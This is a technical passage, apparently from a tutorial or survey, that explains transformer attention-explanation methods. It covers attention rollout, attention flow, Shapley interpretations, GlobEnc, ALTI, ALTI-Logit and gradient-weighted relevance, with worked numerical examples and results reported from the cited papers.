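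Effective attention is useful for checking whether a striking feature of an attention map could have affected anything, but it is not a corrected list of important tokens. The three numbers sum to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some can be negative. The largest is now on the last token, although both original sets had it on the middle one, because the projection depends on the size of the values.

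The null-space argument proves that nobody can work out a head's weights from its output alone, but not that the weights are arbitrary. For a given input, the queries and keys determine exactly one set of weights, and if that set is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the model computed its output from those weights. The model may also be unable to produce some of the alternatives. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can vary the attention scores in at most 64 independent directions, however long the text is, while the null-space argument allows any positive weights that add up to one.

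### One set of weights for every output

Consider a one-layer model in which a classifier reads a head's output directly. Its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=\sum_j a_j\,\bigl(f(h_j)\cdot w_c\bigr)$$

where $w_c$ is the classifier's own vector for that class. Choosing a different class to explain changes every dot product in the sum but none of the attention weights.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model rates negative. The second phrase supports that rating and the first counts against it, but attention weights can't show this difference because they are always positive. Norm-based analysis can't show it either, because the vector lengths it measures are never negative.

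To test how often this misleads, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring token or image region and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. On LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, confidence rose instead in about 40 per cent of cases, both for raw weights and for weights multiplied by vector length, compared with a 50 per cent error rate for guessing the direction at random.

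Context mixing may account for some of these failures, because the weights came from the model's last attention layer. The weights' lack of a sign clearly matters too. The output's sensitivity to a weight can be negative, and on one set of image questions, multiplying each weight by this sensitivity cut the failure rate from 40 to 6 per cent. Using only the sign of the sensitivity cut it to 27 per cent.

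### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the film review where Jain and Wallace moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", different weights gave the same output. They looked for such cases systematically in text classification, question answering and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. They shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. It was often small even when one word had originally received a large weight, and for the film review it was 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same, within 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the weights they found differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. However, in diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence of the disease, changing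 the weights did change the positive predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had too much freedom because it treated the weights as independent of the trained component that computes them and chose new weights separately for every text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single prediction. They also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

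Their own experiments used the same kind of recurrent network, on binary classification only. They first forced the attention weights to be equal, which barely reduced performance on three of the six datasets, so attention could not have explained much there. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

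Next they took the weights from a trained network and built them into a simpler one that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no help to a different model. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
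|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights in the last row come from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Unlike the earlier search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts. On full film reviews, one of these networks classified as well as the original, although its attention differed by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of about 0.69. So alternative attention patterns also exist under this stricter test, but they are less extreme, and on three of the four tasks they were poor guides for the simpler network.

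These results are good evidence that trained attention picks out words that are useful for the task. They are weaker evidence of how the network reached a particular decision, since a word can be useful in general without having driven that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They also found Jain and Wallace's other main result convincing, that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores.

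These figures do not apply directly to transformers, where changing a weight also changes the hidden vectors from which later layers compute their own weights. The more general points still hold, and the null-space argument was originally made for transformers. The objection that alternative weights ignore the component that computes them also applies to the null-space argument.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input tokens should prefer attention to the many methods designed to produce them. It is hard to think of a good reason to prefer raw weights. They still exactly record the proportions in which each head combined its value vectors, and several of the methods that trace influence through a whole transformer start from these weights.

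## Tracing shares forward through the layers

In the two-layer "not good" example, multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gave "not" a share of 0.82. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) extended this calculation to whole models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* and named the method attention rollout. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities instead of proportions. Both methods need only the attention weights from a single run of the model. Later methods keep the multiplication across layers but replace the weights with measurements of what each token contributes.

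### Attention rollout

Rollout takes three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $A^{(l)}$.
2. Combine it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: $\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left: $R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$.

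Each row of $R$ corresponds to one position after the last layer. It lists the estimated share of each input token in the vector at that position, and these shares sum to one. For a classifier like BERT, the row for the classification token serves as the explanation.

The second step represents the residual connection. A layer adds the attention output to the existing vector, so if the value vectors are the hidden vectors, the weights of the new vector are those of $A+I$. Dividing by two makes each row sum to one again. The half comes from this simplification, not from measuring a model, and is correct only if attention and the existing vector contribute equally.

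In the example, leaving out the second step gives 0.82 for "not" and 0.18 for "good", as before. Including it changes the matrices to

$$\hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat a^{(2)}_{\text{readout}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.45&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now "not" receives 0.05 directly and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through the position of "good", for a total of 0.23. "Good" receives 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the remaining 0.50 goes to the readout's own starting vector. "Good" now has a larger share than "not", reversing their earlier order, although the attention weights have not changed.

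To see how much depends on the half, let $\lambda$ be the share that comes from attention, so that $\hat A=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$. The shares at the readout are then

$$\text{not}:\;0.1\lambda+0.72\lambda^2,\qquad \text{good}:\;0.9\lambda-0.72\lambda^2$$

The shares of "not" and "good" are equal when attention supplies $\lambda=5/9$, or about 56 per cent, of each new vector. "Not" has the larger share above that value, and "good" has the larger share below it. Most of the content from "not" has to pass through attention twice, so a small $\lambda$ reduces it more than it reduces the content from "good".

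The example model has no residual connections, so 0.82 is correct and adding the identity would be a mistake. A real transformer has them, so the identity is needed, but giving it a fixed weight of one half can also be badly wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that the half-and-half formula implies an average mixing ratio of 48.6 per cent for an attention block in BERT-base, but they measured 18.8 per cent. The error compounds with depth. Halving a position's own content twelve times leaves about 0.02 per cent of it, compared with about 8 per cent at the measured rate.

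A fixed half can also erase differences between positions. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives an extreme case in which two tokens each put all their attention on the other. Their attention rows have nothing in common, but after the second step both rows are (0.5, 0.5). In less extreme cases the differences shrink gradually. Let $\kappa(A)$ be the largest difference between any two rows of $A$, on a scale from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap. Then

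$$\kappa\bigl(\tfrac12(I+A)\bigr)\le\tfrac12\bigl(1+\kappa(A)\bigr)$$

and the value for a product of matrices is at most the product of their values. If $\kappa(A)$ were 0.5 in every layer, each layer would multiply the largest possible difference by 0.75, and after 24 layers no two rows could differ by more than about 0.001. Rollout would then give every position almost the same list of important tokens. This would not prove that the hidden vectors themselves had become alike. As Rola notes, the calculation leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward blocks. In the image model DINOv2, learned scaling factors also mean that the true residual share is not a half.

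*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces the fixed share of one half with a separate share $\lambda_t$ for each layer, so the matrix for layer $t$ is $(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}$. This makes the formula more flexible, but explaining a particular model still requires measured values of $\lambda_t$.

In text generators, early tokens also gain larger shares because the mask lets them reach more positions than late ones. Suppose that three tokens each spread their attention equally over all the positions the mask allows. After two layers without the identity term, the third position's shares are 0.61 for the first token, 0.28 for the second and 0.11 for itself. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask and advised correcting for this effect before using either method on a text generator. The residual connection partly counteracts the effect. *A Structural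 Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* proves, under its assumptions, that attention in its rollout model can't collapse entirely onto the first token. Attention sinks increase the first token's share further, because rollout treats a large weight on that token as a large share even when its value vector is very short.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, with the same identity term, but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the readout. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and at every position in between, the flow out must equal the flow in. A single route can therefore carry as much as its smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along it.

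In the example with the identity term, the direct pipe to "not" carries 0.05. The route through the position of "good" has pipes with capacities of 0.45 and 0.40, so it carries another 0.40, for a total of 0.45. The only route to "good" has capacities of 0.45 and 0.60, so it also carries 0.45. The two words tie, whereas rollout put "good" slightly ahead. Without the identity term, flow would give 0.90 to "not" and 0.20 to "good", so the assumed residual share changes the result here too.

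With 0.50 for the readout's own vector, these scores add up to 1.40, so they are not shares of a whole. The sum can exceed 1 because the calculation for each token may use capacity that another token's calculation has already used. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the maximum possibility for a token's identity to reach the higher layers. In their examples, flow spread importance over a set of tokens, while rollout produced sharper distinctions. Flow is also slower. By their estimates, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

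### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It gives each player the average amount they add to the payoff over every order in which the players could join. Researchers value it because it satisfies several fairness conditions. For example, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

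Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has these properties when the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They calculate one maximum flow for the whole graph and count the part that passes through a group of tokens as that group's payoff. Blocking one token then leaves the flow through the others unchanged, so each token always adds exactly its own flow, which is its Shapley value.

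A graph can have many maximum flows, which can make the scores ambiguous. A single calculation for the whole example sends 0.05 straight to "not", 0.50 to the readout's own vector and 0.45 to the position of "good". That 0.45 can then be divided between the two words in any way that gives "not" at most 0.40. The total for "not" can be anything from 0.05 to 0.45, and "good" gets the rest of the 0.50 that the two words share. Rollout's result, 0.23 and 0.27, is one of these divisions. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that this ambiguity is common in practice. They add a penalty that grows as any pipe approaches its limits, which leaves exactly one solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

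In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) argue that tokens in one layer can affect each other's flow, contrary to an earlier assumption, because they can compete for capacity further along. Suppose a group's payoff is the most flow its members could carry without the other tokens. "Not" and "good" could each carry 0.45 alone, but only 0.50 together. Whichever word joins second adds just 0.05, so each word's Shapley value is 0.25, not 0.45. Metzger and colleagues instead calculate a separate flow for every token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but they call this result trivial. Any set of scores would be Shapley values if each group's payoff were defined as the sum of its members' scores.

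What the payoff represents matters more than whether it is divided fairly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff, total flow, does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they take it to reflect the model's confidence. It cannot reflect confidence when a classifier reads a single position. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so the total flow between the readout and all inputs is always exactly 1, however confident the model is. Dividing that total fairly does not explain why the model chose one class over another.

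### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a task with a known answer. A model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer and hidden vectors of length 128, and its predictions were right 96 per cent of the time.

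They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. These blank-out scores are a form of leave-one-out score. The table shows how well the ranking of tokens by each method matched the ranking by blank-out scores, as an average rank correlation over 2,000 test sentences:

| Scores for the classification token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
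|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, which the classifier uses, rollout and flow both agreed far better with the blank-out scores than raw attention did. Agreement with gradients at that layer was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

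But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as much as rollout through all six layers. With gradients as the comparison, the first layer's raw weights scored 0.53 and rollout scored 0.54. These results fit the argument about context mixing, which does not apply to the first layer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading the last layer's weights as a map of words, but much weaker evidence that tracing is better than reading the first layer alone.

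The advantage almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that is used in practice, when it was trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. No method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14 in any reported layer. At the last layer, raw attention scored 0.09, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14, on only 100 sentences and with standard deviations of about 0.2. Low agreement with gradients does not prove that the scores are wrong, since gradients have faults of their own, but it does show that the earlier good results on the small model may not carry over to other models.

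The researchers also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. Rollout and flow both agreed with the model's choice of pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his or her] book", but only flow agreed with it in "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love". Two sentences are too few to decide between the methods, and Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

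### Measured contributions instead of weights

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplies matrices across layers, as rollout does, but computes their entries differently. It builds on Kobayashi and colleagues' exact decomposition of the attention block, which expresses the output at each position as a sum of one vector per token. The vector that a position contributes to itself already includes the residual connection, so its share does not have to be assumed. GlobEnc tracks these vectors through the layer's second normalization and uses their lengths as the contributions in each matrix.

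To see which changes mattered, the researchers compared several versions on BERT models trained for three tasks. These were film-review sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. The figures are average rank correlations with a form of Gradient×Input:

| What goes into the matrices | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
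| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual share fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The above and the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The above and the second normalization (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard rollout, in the top row, ranked the words of a film review slightly worse than chance by this measure. Measuring the residual share raised its correlation by 0.32 to 0.43, and using vector lengths helped even more. Multiplying across layers also helped. For sentiment, no single layer's contributions had a correlation above 0.41, compared with 0.77 for GlobEnc at the last layer.

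The collapse in the second-to-last row shows that adding a real component of the model can make an explanation much worse. Each normalization multiplies the numbers in a vector by learned factors, a few of which are extreme. In BERT, the extreme factors of the two normalizations tend to counteract each other, and Modarressi and colleagues suspect that including only one leaves a distortion that the other would partly cancel.

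GlobEnc omits what the feed-forward block computes. The block is nonlinear, so its output does not split exactly into one part per token, and GlobEnc follows only the content that bypasses the block through the residual connection. It still measures the length of vectors without their direction, so it would give the tokens with the earlier vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) shares of 43, 43 and 14 per cent.

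ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, corrects this by measuring how close each vector is to the output. Ferrando and colleagues start from the same decomposition of the attention block. Let $y_i$ be the block's output at position $i$ and $T_i(x_j)$ the part of it that comes from position $j$. The contribution of $j$ to $i$ is

$$d_{ij}=\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ik})}$$

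Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part that equals the whole output has distance zero and gets the highest score, while a part whose distance from the output exceeds the output's length scores zero. In the example, the output has length 1 and the three vectors are at distances 4, 4 and 0 from it, so the third token receives the entire contribution. The method then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, $R=C^{(L)}\cdots C^{(1)}$, as rollout does, but without an identity term.

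Summing absolute values instead of squares limits the influence of a few dimensions in which hidden vectors have extremely large values. For BERT, most of the benefit came from using distance instead of length. On film-review sentences, removing the words that a length-based method ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by an average of 0.134. The reduction was 0.300 for distances with squared values and 0.317 for ALTI's final version, compared with 0.074 for rollout and 0.174 for GlobEnc. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, which suggests that its large effect in GlobEnc had more to do with the distortion of lengths than with missing information.

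Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI to ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. ALTI's explanations varied less across the models than those of gradient methods, although stable explanations are not necessarily faithful.

The distance measure can give every token a score of zero. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0), and both vectors are farther from it than its length. Both scores are then zero and the formula divides by zero, although the first token clearly pushed the output in its final direction. This is probably rare, because in most blocks the position's own content is close to the output. The measure also has no negative scores, so it can't show that one token counteracted another. Like GlobEnc, ALTI leaves out the feed-forward block's computation and the classifier, so its scores are the same whichever class is being explained.

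### Connecting the shares to a chosen output

ALTI-Logit, by Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adds the missing connection to the output for models that generate text. Because of the residual connections, the final vector at the last position is the sum of the starting embedding and everything the blocks have added, so the logit of a candidate word $w$ splits in the same way. Leaving out constant terms, it is

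$$\text{logit}_w=x^{0}_t\cdot u_w+\sum_l\sum_j T^{\,l}_{tj}(x^{\,l-1}_j)\cdot u_w+\sum_l o^{\,l}_t\cdot u_w$$

Here $t$ is the last position, $u_w$ is the column of the output matrix for $w$, and $o^{\,l}_t$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $l$. Each term is the number of logits that some part of the model added, or took away if the term is negative.

The middle terms belong to hidden vectors at positions $j$, which are already mixtures of several tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each term among the input tokens according to their ALTI shares in that vector, and adds up the results over all layers. In the paper's example, a model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, two hidden vectors add 10 and 4 logits to the score of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

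The same calculation can explain why the model preferred one word to another. Ferrando and colleagues subtract the scores for the rejected word from those for the chosen one. The method attributed GPT-2 Small's preference for "has" over "have" to the singular subject, "report". The main test of the method also used grammar, and it identified the relevant words better than gradients or word removal did.

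ALTI-Logit takes the output into account only at the last step of each route. It still divides contributions among input tokens according to their shares in a hidden vector, regardless of how those shares affect the score. Suppose the embeddings of "not" and "good" in the two-layer example are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the classifier's vector for a negative review is (2, −1, 0). "Not" then supports a negative rating and "good" opposes it. The exact contributions are 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 for "not" and 0.18 × (−1) = −0.18 for "good", which add up to 1.46.

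ALTI-Logit starts from the hidden vectors in layer 2. The position of "not" adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the position of "good", whose vector is now (0.8, 0.2, 0), adds 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. ALTI attributes 0.8 of that vector to "not" and 0.2 to "good", so "not" receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.26 = 1.21 and "good" receives 0.2 × 1.26 = 0.25. The total is still 1.46, but "good" now appears to support the negative rating, so a decomposition can add up exactly to the output and still give a word the wrong sign.

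ALTI-Logit also does not trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to individual words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the method as splitting the logit into token contributions, feed-forward contributions and constant terms. Ferrando and colleagues found, for example, that one component of a feed-forward block favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", as in "William described this movie". ALTI-Logit credits the resulting increase in the noun's logit to the block, even though the word "this" triggered it.

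In the attention blocks, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the scaling in each normalization as constants. It can trace what the word "not" contributed through the value vectors, but it can't trace any effect the word had on where a head attended. The method also depends on the model's design. Arras and colleagues adapted it to the Llama family but not to BERT, which normalizes after each block and would have required a substantial redesign of the method. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using it for debugging alongside other methods, not as a definitive explanation.

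A newer method includes the feed-forward block when measuring each layer. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) gradually change a block's input from a reference value to its actual value and add up the gradients along the way. The resulting contributions sum exactly to the change in the length of the output, measured from its reference value, even for a nonlinear block. They do this separately for attention and the rest of the layer, then combine the results and compare them with a direct measurement of the whole layer. On BERT-base, the match depended mainly on the reference value for attention, and was among the best when they used the embedding of the token whose output they were explaining. The method measures how much a vector changes, not how that change affects a chosen prediction.

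## Weighting attention by its effect on the output

Rollout gives the same shares whichever class is being explained, and ALTI-Logit takes the output into account only at the last step of each route. Another family of methods measures how strongly the chosen output depends on each attention weight in every layer, and uses the result to select which weights to follow. Most of these methods discard weights that lower the chosen output's score.

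### Some heads matter far more than others

Rollout averages all heads equally. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave a good reason not to in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They studied translation models whose encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 48 heads in six layers. They measured each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the score of the word the model is about to produce and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. They stopped at the encoder layer they were interested in and added up the share of the score, called relevance, that had reached each head. Later work calls this version partial LRP because it stops before the input words.

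In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the others. Many of them attended to an adjacent word or to a grammatical partner, such as the subject of a verb. The top head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head put its largest weight on the rarest word in 66 per cent of sentences, excluding those made up only of very common words.

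The researchers then trained the models further with a penalty that switched heads off. In an English-to-Russian model, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, by only 0.15 points. Heads with a recognizable role were the last to be switched off. The remaining heads could adapt during this training, so the other 38 may have contributed to the output before it. Still, an equal average over all 48 would consist mostly of heads that the model could learn to do without.

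### A relevance value and a gradient for each weight

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, extended this idea from whole heads to single attention weights, and from one layer to all of them. For a chosen class $t$, their method computes two numbers for every attention weight. The first is a relevance value, found by starting LRP with 1 at the output for class $t$ and 0 at all others. The second is the gradient $\partial y_t/\partial a_{ij}$, which measures how fast the score for class $t$ changes with that weight.

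The method multiplies the two numbers, sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads of the layer. It then adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the layers together, as rollout does:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\bigl(0,\;\nabla A^{(l)}_h\odot R^{(l)}_h\bigr),\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The explanation is the row of $C$ for the classification token, with the entries for special tokens removed. For an image, the remaining scores form a grid with one score per patch, which the method enlarges to the size of the image.

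The gradient corrects some faults of raw attention weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the dot product of the value vector it multiplies and the gradient of the output with respect to the head's result. A sink with a very short value vector therefore tends to get a small gradient, however large its weight. A head that barely affects the class score gets small gradients everywhere. The gradient is computed for one class, so the map can change with the class. For pictures of a dog with a cat and of an elephant with a zebra, the method produced a separate map for each animal.

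### Why matrix products and skip connections need normalization

LRP normally divides relevance among a layer's inputs in proportion to how much each one contributed, so the total stays the same. This property, called conservation, fails when a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as attention does with its weights and value vectors. Suppose a layer computes 2 × 3 = 6 and the result has relevance 1. Without the 2, the result would be zero, so the standard formula gives the 2 all of the relevance. It also gives the 3 all of the relevance for the same reason, so the total doubles.

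Skip (residual) connections also cause a problem, because relevance values can become very large when the numbers being added nearly cancel. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, and the result has relevance 1, the two inputs receive relevance of 100 and −99. The total is still correct, but further additions can inflate the individual values again.

Chefer and colleagues solve both problems by rescaling. Let $S$ be the relevance to be divided, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the standard formula gives to the two inputs. The method changes them to

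$$S\,\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S\,\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}$$

In the multiplication, each factor now gets 0.5. In the addition, the inputs get about 0.503 and 0.497. The shares again add up to the right total, and neither can exceed it. But the −99 lowered the result, and after rescaling it appears to have supported the result almost as much as the 100 did. The normalization therefore loses some negative evidence even before the method sets negative products to zero.

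### The image experiments and the source of the gain

The main experiments used the base version of the Vision Transformer. For the deletion test, the researchers masked the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in ranked order and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images, using mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between map and outline by the total area they cover. The table shows the main comparison alongside the ablation, in which they removed parts of their own method. All figures are percentages.

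| Scores used | Layers | Deletion area (lower is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Last only | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Attention weights (rollout) | All | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Relevance (partial LRP) | Last only | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| Relevance × gradient | Last only | 18.01 | 59.93 |
| Relevance × attention weights | All | 18.23 | 59.88 |
| Relevance × gradient (full method) | All | 17.03 | 61.95 |

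The full method did best on both tests, but most of its advantage over raw attention came from using relevance and gradients to weight attention in the last layer. This alone raised the mIoU from 46.37 to 59.93, and adding all the other layers raised it by only two more points. The deletion test showed a similar split. The weighted last layer also beat rollout through the whole network, whereas a layer near the input reached an mIoU of only 39.06. Chefer and colleagues also attribute the advantage mostly to combining relevance with gradients.

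This fits poorly with the argument that, because of context mixing, a map from the last layer should often point to the wrong token. However, such errors may matter less in images. If patches mix mainly with their neighbours, as words do in BERT, a misplaced score usually lands on another part of the same object and has little effect on either test. In a phrase like "not good", a score placed on the neighbouring word instead would reverse the explanation.

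*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found more benefit in combining layers. The usual deletion test removes pixels cumulatively, so it never measures the effect of the lowest-ranked pixels while the rest of the image is intact. Wu and colleagues instead blanked out one group of pixels at a time and checked whether groups with higher scores had larger effects. A misordered pair counted more heavily if the two groups' scores were far apart. By this measure, both using gradients and combining layers markedly improved attention-based explanations. The test depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so it can detect improvements that the 2021 tests would miss.

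There is modest evidence that the maps depend on the class. When the researchers explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, the deletion area fell from 17.03 to 16.04, while for partial LRP it stayed at 19.64. The outlines measure plausibility as much as faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether a map should cover the whole object or only the decisive spots, and say they aimed to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks.

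### A simpler rule without relevance propagation

Computing relevance requires special code for every type of layer. In a second paper, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance value with the attention weight itself:

$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\bigl(0,\;\nabla A_h\odot A_h\bigr),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

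The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer's update, from first to last, multiplies it by $I+\bar A$. A weight times its gradient estimates how much the class score would fall if that weight dropped to zero and everything else stayed the same. An ordinary backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the method needs access only to the attention blocks.

On the Vision Transformer, the simpler rule had a deletion area of 17.32, compared with 17.03 for the original method. In the reverse test, the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and a larger area is better. There the simpler rule did slightly better, with 54.61 against 54.16. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary here. That seems fair for its role in their first method, where the relevance values and the gradients were both used to identify the weights that mattered.

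### What happens to opposing evidence

To apply the rule to the two-layer "not good" example, let the input values be −1 for "not" and 3 for "good", and let a negative output mean a negative review. The readout is then 0.82 × (−1) + 0.18 × 3 = −0.28, so the model classifies the review as negative. The score used to explain that decision is the negative of the output, 0.28. If the attention weights stay fixed, "not" contributes exactly +0.82 to this score and "good" contributes −0.54.

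After layer 1, the position of "not" still holds −1 and the position of "good" holds −0.2. In layer 2, the score's gradient is 1 for the weight on "not" and 0.2 for the weight on "good". Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for "not" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "good".

In layer 1, the position of "good" puts a weight of 0.8 on "not", with a gradient of 0.9, which gives 0.72. It puts a weight of 0.2 on itself, with a gradient of −2.7. The product is −0.54, which the rule replaces with zero. The position of "not" has a weight of 1 on itself and a gradient of 0.1. The example has no residual connections, so the identity matrices drop out:

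$$\bar A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0&0\\0.72&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar a^{(2)}_{\text{readout}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.18&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying them gives "not" a score of 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.72, or about 0.14, and gives "good" a score of 0. The rule identifies the word that drove the decision, which rollout with identity terms failed to do. But a reader of the map would think "good" was irrelevant, when it cancelled about two thirds of the effect of "not".

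The size of the score is also misleading. The layer-1 entries for "not", 0.10 and 0.72, already add up to the exact contribution of 0.82, because each gradient measures the effect on the final score. Multiplying them by the layer-2 entries counts that effect a second time. The scores can rank the tokens of one input, but they don't measure how much each token contributes to the output.

Explaining the opposite class does not recover the missing evidence. If the score is the output itself, both layer-2 entries become negative and the rule removes them, so every word scores zero, although "good" contributes +0.54 to a positive rating. Keeping the negative products does not solve the problem either. For the negative class, "not" would score 0.14 and "good" −0.10, which have the right signs, but the scores for the positive class would be the same, because the two minus signs along each route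 cancel. Removing negative values avoids this kind of error but hides everything that counted against the class.

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries two alternatives to removal: the full signed gradient and the gradient's absolute value. The absolute value is meant to exclude the classifier's influence and describe only the attention. In the example, it would give "good" a score of +0.10 for either class, as though the word supported both.

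The order of the steps also matters because the rule removes negative products before averaging over heads. If one head's product for a token is +3 and another's is −3, their effects cancel, but the token still receives a score of 1.5.

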